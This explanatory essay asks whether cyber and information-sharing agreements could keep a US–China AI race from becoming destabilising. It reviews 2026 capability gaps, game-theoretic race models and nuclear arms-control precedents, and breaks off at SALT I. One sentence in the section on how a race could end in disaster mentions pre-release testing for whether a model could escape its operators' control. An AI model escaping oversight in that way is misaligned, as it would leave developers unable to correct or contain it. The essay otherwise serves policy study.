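# Can international cooperation on cyber conflict and information sharing prevent a destabilising AI arms race?

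## What would make an AI race between major powers destabilising?

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up or expand AI development because they fear a rival's progress. Most discussion concerns the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI systems and regard each other as their main military competitor. Both governments expect AI to bring economic growth and stronger armed forces, and neither can be sure what the other would do with a lead. Diplomats and researchers have proposed remedies such as promises to keep cyber operations away from certain targets, exchanges of information about AI dangers, hotlines, inspections, and limits on development. Whether any of these would help depends on what makes the race dangerous.

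Competition becomes destabilising when it gives one side a reason to attack, or to run a risk that it would refuse if it had no rival. Two countries can compete to build faster trains without creating either incentive, so a race is not dangerous in itself.

### Terms from the nuclear age

Most of the vocabulary for discussing arms races comes from the Cold War. Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons. Either part of that definition can hold without the other.

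Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first. If both sides keep nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, a surprise attack will not prevent retaliation, so neither side gains much from launching one even when war looks close. If they instead park their bombers on open airfields, both know that whoever attacks first destroys the other's force on the ground. Arms-race stability concerns the temptation to build more weapons. A state with enough well-hidden missiles does not need to respond when its rival adds a hundred more. But if the rival builds missile defences, every interceptor cuts the number of the state's missiles that would get through, and the obvious response is to build more missiles.

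The interceptors also illustrate the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The dilemma is severe for AI because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, can also find flaws in a rival's.

States have two broad kinds of remedy. Confidence-building measures, such as notices, visits and hotlines, lower the risk that states misread each other without limiting their capabilities. Arms control is an agreement between rivals that limits what they build, deploy or do. It usually needs verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. Inspectors could count missiles. For AI the nearest equivalent is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Compute is easier to track because it takes up buildings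 and draws a great deal of electricity. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are far harder to track. Whoever copies them has the model, so a single theft could wipe out a lead that cost billions of dollars.

### The competition at the end of 2026

American companies lead in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier (the most capable current models) as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies train competitive models, and no similar trio dominates. Some newcomers have unexpected origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. An American president who wanted to slow the frontier would therefore have to deal with three companies, while China's leaders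 would have to deal with dozens. However, Chinese regulators already require developers to register and test models, as *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) points out.

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is mostly estimated in months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single index of capability, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's newest model, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

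*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap that sounds small as a percentage can equal several months of progress. In 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. Eight points is roughly 5 per cent of GPT-5's score of about 150, and corresponds to four months of progress.

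The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, one of which measured whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. That result may matter more for the risk of conflict than any general score, since breaking into a rival's networks is among the likelier uses a government would have for a capable model.

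The gap is even wider in hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. Together these match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The study combined estimates of Huawei's chip sales with an estimate of how much power the site could use, based on how much heat the cooling units visible in satellite images could remove.

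The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of the range is only an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye's search found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which tracks construction there, projects that the site will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to American export controls.

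Chinese models trail American ones by only months, even though Chinese hardware trails by much more. Sheehan credits the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. In the forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) add that part of China's capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Their account fits a report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that the Chinese developer Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing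 power overseas. These details come from unnamed insiders. If they are right, the size of the gap depends a good deal on how well American companies protect their technology.

The American lead may also be growing because AI now does part of the work of AI research, and whoever has the better models gets more of that help. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations had already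 suggested, after the release of DeepSeek V4, that the American lead might be growing for this reason. A rival can live with a lead of seven months, but perhaps not with one that keeps growing because better models speed up research.

### How a race could end in disaster

Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests whether it can help someone design a pathogen or escape its operators' control, fixes any problems, and tests again. If a rival is only a few months behind, each month spent on this work uses up a month of the developer's lead. Sheehan argues that ignorance makes the pressure worse, because leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume it has none and come to see their own caution as a handicap. The race can therefore become dangerous even if neither side is reckless, as long as each believes the other is. Since even the best researchers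 do not know how to keep AI systems safe as they grow more powerful, skipping safety work could lead to an accident that spreads across borders.

Some of this pressure comes from competition between American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have reason to rush even if China had no AI industry. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove one excuse for cutting safety work, but the companies would still have a commercial motive to cut it.

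War could also start from a mistake. Suppose a power grid fails during a naval standoff, and investigators find traces of an AI agent in its control systems. Officials then have a few hours to decide whether the cause is a malfunction, a criminal gang or the start of an attack. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses this problem. Xiao Qian argues there that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. Qi Haotian adds that military AI shortens the time for decisions, and that leaders who rely on its advice also inherit any errors from flawed data, deepfakes or tampering. AI-run cyberattacks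 give leaders more incidents to misread. Two states could still go to war by mistake in this way whichever was ahead, and even if both had stopped building AI altogether.

The most serious possibility is a deliberate attack by a state that fears falling behind for good. Qi describes a nuclear version, in which better AI for reconnaissance and targeting might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and so tempt it to try. The weaker side, no longer sure that its weapons would survive, faces a "use it or lose it" choice.

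A similar logic could apply before AI threatens anyone's missiles. If AI speeds up AI research, a trailing government may conclude that the gap will only widen and that the leader will soon be able to dictate terms to it. It might then decide that waiting is worse than acting, and bomb data centres or sabotage the training of new models while it still can. For the attack to make sense, the government would have to be confident both that the lead was about to become permanent and that an attack would prevent this. The evidence for the first belief is thin, since METR measured only one company's pace over a limited period, but a frightened government may not wait for better evidence.

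### Is "arms race" the right name?

Some specialists think "arms race" is the wrong term because AI is a general-purpose civilian technology, closer to electricity than to missiles. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues, notes that China's strategic documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can learn and reason across all fields. They call for computing networks, industrial applications and the spread of AI through the economy. Lu says the United States follows a "model-centric" path that concentrates resources on a few companies and ever more capable models. Gul draws a similar contrast. If these specialists are right, the two countries have different goals, and much of the investment would go ahead without a rival. The term may also do harm. Xiao warns that when governments treat every advance as the other side's loss, cooperation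 on safety becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

Qi takes nearly the opposite view in the same volume. President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the Chinese military, and the US government wants AI in its own forces quickly to keep its advantage. When one side deploys something new, the other feels pressure to match it. China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but Qi observes that neither country is willing to look weak. The US government makes little effort to deny that it is racing, and titled its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*.

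Qi also thinks that "security dilemma" is too kind a description, because both states want to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, not just to protect what they have. This matters for cooperation because reassurance does much less to calm a state that wants an advantage than one that wants only to be safe.

The military argument better explains what governments do. Lu's essay leaves out the armed forces, which makes the civilian picture look simpler than it is. But the military argument is overstated as an account of the whole industry, since Chinese developers, as Gul notes, compete with each other as fiercely as with foreign rivals, and no treaty would end that. The term "arms race" fits the part of AI development that governments order, pay for or excuse because of what a rival is doing. It is unclear how large that part is, but it is the part that an agreement between governments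 might be able to change.

### What would count as success

Three standards apply to every instrument, from a hotline to a treaty with inspectors. The most demanding is whether it stops the race, meaning that both states halt development at an agreed point and stay there. A less demanding standard is whether it slows the race, so that development continues but happens later or on a smaller scale than fear of the rival would otherwise have produced. The third is whether it makes the race less likely to end in accident or war, whatever its effect on capabilities.

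An instrument can meet one standard and fail another. A hotline doesn't stop or slow anyone, but it might still prevent a war over a misread blackout. A slowdown would buy time for safety testing, but if only the leader slowed, the trailing state might draw level and the leader might panic. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer care more about how large the gap between American and Chinese companies would be if the American ones slowed down than about how many months it is today. Chinese companies would also slow down where their progress relies on American models, but would catch up where it is homegrown.

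Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and aims mainly at the third standard, through exchanges that help each country build safer systems and learn what precautions the other is taking. These exchanges might also make the race less intense. Sheehan grants that they may well not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

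## Does knowing more about a rival slow a race or speed it up?

In a simple model of an AI race, two states are each building a powerful AI system. Each can be careful, testing its work thoroughly before moving on, or it can rush. If both are careful, both end up with a useful technology and each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, neither gains a lead and an accident becomes more likely, so each gets 1. A state that is careful while its rival rushes loses the race and gets 0. The kind of game depends on the payoff to a state that rushes while its rival is careful. The table shows a state's own payoffs for two possible values of that payoff.

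| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, if winning alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, if shared danger cuts that to 2 | 2 | 1 |

If winning alone is worth 4, each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both states therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance is useless here because a government with proof that its rival is careful can win by rushing.

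Now suppose that a hastily built system endangers everybody, including the state that built it, which cuts the payoff for winning alone to 2. A state now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the average payoff is 3p for being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for rushing. The two are equal when p is one half. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of a careful rival will rush (1.4 against 1.2), and one that sees a 60 per cent chance will be careful (1.8 against 1.6). Credible information about a rival can therefore change a government's choice even if neither government's goals change.

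### How dangerous must the race be?

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes the bleaker view that it is, at least in its title. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar for companies, which race once the market is large enough, even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that it is not. The post adds that if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the chance of catastrophe is very low, both sides prefer racing together to pausing together. In that case, better information would not bring about mutual restraint.

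Much depends on how likely a disaster is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out the thresholds in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk generally rises as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

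If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can settle into "pacing", which means advancing together no faster than safety does, and always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are possible. One of the paper's examples falls in this middle range. By its formulas, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 times their starting profit rate if they pace together, and 0.34 times if they race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither will start alone. This is the stag hunt again, so each firm's choice depends heavily on what it believes about the other.

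### Why more information can raise the risk

The worked game treats knowledge of a rival as a single number, the chance that the rival will be careful. Governments also learn how capable their rivals are, and this knowledge can make matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks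 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues vary what the teams know and, in each case, look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would want to be the only one to change its choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a one-in-n chance of winning, and in that case it would now win with a more dangerous AI. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

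If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take less care over safety than strong ones. With two teams and full enmity, each sets its safety level at half its capability. If every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead in capability over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1.

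Putting two teams into these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| What the teams know | Capability matters a lot, full enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | Corner-cutting matters more, half the enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in both columns when teams do not know where they stand. Such a team has a reason not to cut corners, because it may already be well ahead, and cutting them would then add danger for no benefit. It loses that reason once it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

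The comparison between private and public knowledge is less clear-cut. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins, which happens only if all the others are weak too. When everything is public, the danger comes from close contests. As μ grows, the chance of a close contest falls more slowly than the chance that every team is weak, so public knowledge ends up more dangerous. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and corner-cutting counts for a lot, as the right-hand column shows.

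Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is no longer true. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, and government testers publish scores. Each developer now knows its own capabilities and can choose whether to disclose them or keep them secret. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements, an effect their formulas leave out.

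### When knowing the gap calms the race

Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to make one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes him among its examples. The paper revises the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, which assumes that the side with the best score always wins. In a real research race the weaker side may get lucky, so the new model adds a number, m, called decisiveness, for how much luck matters.

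Two states again trade safety against performance, k, which is capability minus safety. State i beats state j with probability e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If m is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning. A state that cuts its safety from complete to half gains 0.5 in performance. A state with a lead of that size wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1, 95 per cent when m is 6 and over 99 per cent when m is 10.

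Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. If states discover that they are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a decisive race, even a tiny advantage is worth a lot to two nearly equal rivals, so the harm from discovering a close race outweighs the benefit of discovering a wide gap. When luck matters more, a small advantage is hardly worth the danger, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6.

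In both models, enmity increases the danger, and states that know nothing are at least as safe as states that know only their own capability. As m becomes very large, the leader's safety under public information becomes what Armstrong and colleagues calculated, the gap divided by enmity. But Armstrong and colleagues treat information as a hazard except when enmity is low, while Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capability is the safer policy unless the race is highly decisive.

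They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions, while the other's carelessness can still ruin both. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is total, and both contribute equally to safety, each may take as little as half the care it would take if only the winner's work were dangerous. AI probably fits this case better, since a trailing laboratory can also have an accident.

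Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical examples to argue that knowing more about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have slowed the race. In the case of Sputnik, better information sped the race up. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the Soviet launch in October 1957. Afterwards the Americans knew that they were narrowly behind, and they launched a satellite within four months. These cases show that both effects are possible, but not which is more common, because Emery-Xu and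 colleagues chose them to illustrate their model.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when developers can predict what their investment will bring. The race for the atomic bomb became decisive in this sense around 1942. Two years earlier, estimates of the uranium needed had ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. If AI comes to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might be enough to win, which would make the race highly decisive. Governments would then most want to know exact capabilities, but publishing them would be dangerous.

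### When does a laggard gamble?

A trailing state may also respond to bad news by taking bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this with two states that decide in each period whether to use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that uses it can choose a more powerful version, which improves its chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

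A laggard waits if it is so far behind that even the most reckless version would give it little chance, or if it is only moderately hostile to the leader and could tolerate losing. The danger comes from a laggard that is very hostile and fairly close. It can win, but only by skimping on safety, and the leader may then take more risk too. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind but still in contention, and so more tempted to cheat than the leaders or those with no hope. In this situation the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, the opposite of what the earlier models suggest about close races.

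An experiment with human players had a similar result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a race of at least five rounds, in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those who fell behind had a continuing incentive to make them. A taste for risk did not fully explain the pattern, since early choices and the opponent's behaviour also mattered. This is weak evidence about states, because heads of government have advisers and far more to lose, but it suggests that the fear of falling behind can make people reckless when they otherwise would not be.

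China could be the dangerous laggard in 2026. Its AI models trail by seven months, which keeps it in contention, and its relations with the United States are hostile. But the theoretical model doesn't measure gaps in months, so it can't be used to tell whether a seven-month gap is dangerous. If it is, publishing better measurements of the gap would not calm anyone.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

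In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each developer chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a static race like this leaves out questions about what rivals can observe and how they coordinate over time. Real governments can watch each other for years and retaliate against bad behaviour, which makes bargains possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, studies a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

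The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making bombs. In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit, and any of them might be the breakthrough to "transformative AI". The first state to reach it gains permanently, and the other loses.

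Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gives up its chance to reach the breakthrough first. In return, it gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both sides suffer fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and the race begins.

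Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary AI discoveries bring only modest benefits, such a deal is easiest if the laggard is hopelessly behind. The laggard then accepts the bargain, or drops out without being offered one. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable, a laggard would keep researching however far behind it was, and the leader has to decide whether stopping it is worth what the deal requires. A leader with a huge advantage sees no need for a deal, while a laggard that is nearly level would rather try to win. A deal is then possible only at some middle distance, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the laggard refuses if it is one discovery behind, both sides accept if it is two behind, and the leader refuses if it is three or more behind. If ordinary discoveries are very valuable, no deal is possible at any distance.

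Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the deal fails whatever the gap between the rivals, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything.

Paying the laggard in money sometimes works less well than sharing knowledge. The leader keeps all its discoveries, so the gap widens until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal. This is a commitment problem, a common reason for states to refuse deals that would benefit both sides. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard can still return to the race.

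Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. States without nuclear weapons, some within a decade of being able to build them, insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, but also that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

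In a version for AI, China would give up a dangerous line of research in exchange for older discoveries from American developers. But China already gets much of this knowledge without promising anything, through published research and, as tilmanr and Schaeffer describe, through distillation and espionage. American companies would need to protect their discoveries better before they could trade them for restraint.

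Stafford and Trager find that, for some parameter values in their model, the bargain survives even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This happens mainly when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and damaging. They also find that the bargain can survive when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, because the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule.

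Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to let each firm hide a new AI system for a fixed period before releasing it, and find that this secrecy can undermine restraint. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can build up a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. If the risk of disaster is very high, pacing can survive any delay, and if the risk is low enough, pacing fails anyway. In the middle range, where the firms could either pace or race, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Knowledge of a rival's capability makes restraint possible here, the reverse of its effect in Armstrong's model, because the firms can use it to enforce their understanding.

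### How a safety warning can speed up a rival

Warning others about a dangerous capability usually reveals what a laboratory has built, because the laboratory can usually find the capability only by building a model that has it. This makes it harder to share information about danger, which otherwise seems the easiest kind to share because everyone benefits from avoiding an accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure helped defenders repair the software, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic had built.

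*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to publish a warning, which takes resources to prepare. Defenders can use the warning to make an accident less likely, but a competitor who sees it may keep to its planned pace or speed up. The warning proves only that the hazard exists. However, dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it is also some evidence that the laboratory has made progress.

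A competitor that learns of a laboratory's dangerous findings will speed up, at least sometimes, if the findings signal enough progress to outweigh the danger they confirm. The competitor must still be able to close the gap, because news of progress would discourage it if the lead were insurmountable. Laboratories with the most to lose from pursuit therefore keep quiet more often, even when they hold the same evidence. Their silence partly protects the laboratories that do speak, because the competitor knows that many of the most advanced ones have disclosed nothing.

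In Ding's example, 70 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. With no outside reward for reporting, a warning leads the rival to speed up 11 per cent of the time, but the overall chance of an accident still falls by 0.020 percentage points. A modest subsidy for warnings nearly doubles that reduction, to 0.039 points. A large subsidy produces more warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points.

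The fall in risk without subsidies is a general result in the model. If a laboratory benefits from warning only through a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when that benefit outweighs the danger from the rival's response. The result would not hold if the warning protected the laboratory's own customers while the faster race mostly endangered other people.

Ding's most useful finding is that, at an intermediate subsidy, adding a channel for confidential reports to defenders cuts the share of public warnings that provoke pursuit from 61 per cent to 8 per cent. The competitor does not know about these reports. The channel also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Two American companies could use a channel like this by reporting to a common body that kept their secrets. It would be harder for two rival governments, because the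 government that needs the warning to protect its networks is also the competitor.

There is little evidence that real rivals behave this way. Ding acknowledges that public records do not show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's plans. In a clearer case, outside safety, OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding also cites *The simple game theory of AI race* (Biais, Landier and Vives, 2026) as one of the models in which limits on what rivals can observe affect how much risk they take.

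### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the option of attacking a rival, for example by bombing a data centre. They cover accidents, and some also cover the pace of development, but a government that discovers it is falling behind for good can only race harder or give up. Making a large gap between rivals public might therefore reduce the risk of accidents in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues while increasing the risk of war in the real world.

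The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but each country has several rival companies, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues extra teams usually add danger. The models assume that the players agree on how likely a disaster is, but governments may disagree. A leader who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched sees a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried leader sees a stag hunt. Evidence of the rival's good behaviour would sway only the worried leader.

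A larger gap is that most of these models assume information is true and everyone believes it. Khrushchev's boasts were false, yet the American government acted on a similar picture for years. The formulas also omit the risk that evidence strong enough to convince a suspicious government would expose secrets its armed forces could use. Because enmity and decisiveness have no agreed units either, the models can show only the direction of a change's effect under stated conditions, not the probability that a particular exchange between Washington and Beijing would help.

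### Capability, safety practice and intentions

Information about capability is the riskiest kind for rivals to share while they are still racing. It can calm states that are far apart in capability, but it can also provoke states that are close, or a hostile laggard that still has a chance of winning. Once rivals agree to slow down, they need this information, because neither side can punish cheating it cannot detect. Governments should therefore be reluctant to publish precise capability figures without an agreement, but much more willing to exchange them as part of a limit both sides have accepted.

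The case for sharing safety practices is stronger. Sheehan worried that leaders who know nothing of a rival's precautions will assume it has none. In the stag hunt, evidence of those precautions moves p above one half. Sharing the techniques themselves should also help, since faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it never removes the possibility of a race.

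Stafford and colleagues add a complication they call risk compensation. If a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it, which can raise the total risk. They find this is less of a problem between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, because bitter enemies are more willing to use dangerous versions anyway. Safety techniques may therefore be worth sharing even when relations are poor, provided they do not reveal how advanced the sender's models are.

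Information about intentions could do the most good, but it is also the hardest to convey. In the models that include enmity, reducing it never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared technology, but their formulas do not show how one government could persuade another that it wants safety more than dominance. A public statement would not be enough, because a state planning to rush would say the same thing. Leaving expensive chips idle would be more convincing, but a state could prove it had done so only by letting its rival see how many chips it has.

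## What did nuclear arms control achieve, and how?

American and Soviet leaders spent more than 40 years trying to get evidence that the other side was showing restraint, though neither side wanted foreigners near its weapons. They solved parts of this problem, usually slowly, and their record is the main precedent for limits on AI.

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Its inspectors would travel freely, and no government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. The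 talks had stalled by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan would have stopped the nuclear arms race far more completely than any later agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. But it asked the Soviet Union, which was behind, to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet government distrusted the United States, so it had strong reason to refuse.

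### A hotline and rules for ships

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, urgent letters between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried typed messages because the designers wanted leaders to have time to read carefully before replying, according to Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. The two powers later used it dozens of times. In the Six-Day War of 1967, for example, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were flying to a damaged American ship, not joining the fighting.

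The hotline meets only the last of the three standards, a lower risk of accident or war. It could lower that risk only if both sides were willing to answer, which has been a problem with the lines between Washington and Beijing.

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, captains had to keep clear of the other side's ships, stop aiming guns and missile launchers at them in mock attacks, and signal their own manoeuvres. Each navy also gave several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping, and officers from both met every year to review incidents. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), concluded that serious incidents became rarer. The agreement could not prevent deliberate contact, though. In February 1988 Soviet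 ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that they had any right to be there.

### Counting missiles from space

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range weapons, known as SALT I, in May 1972. One part, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

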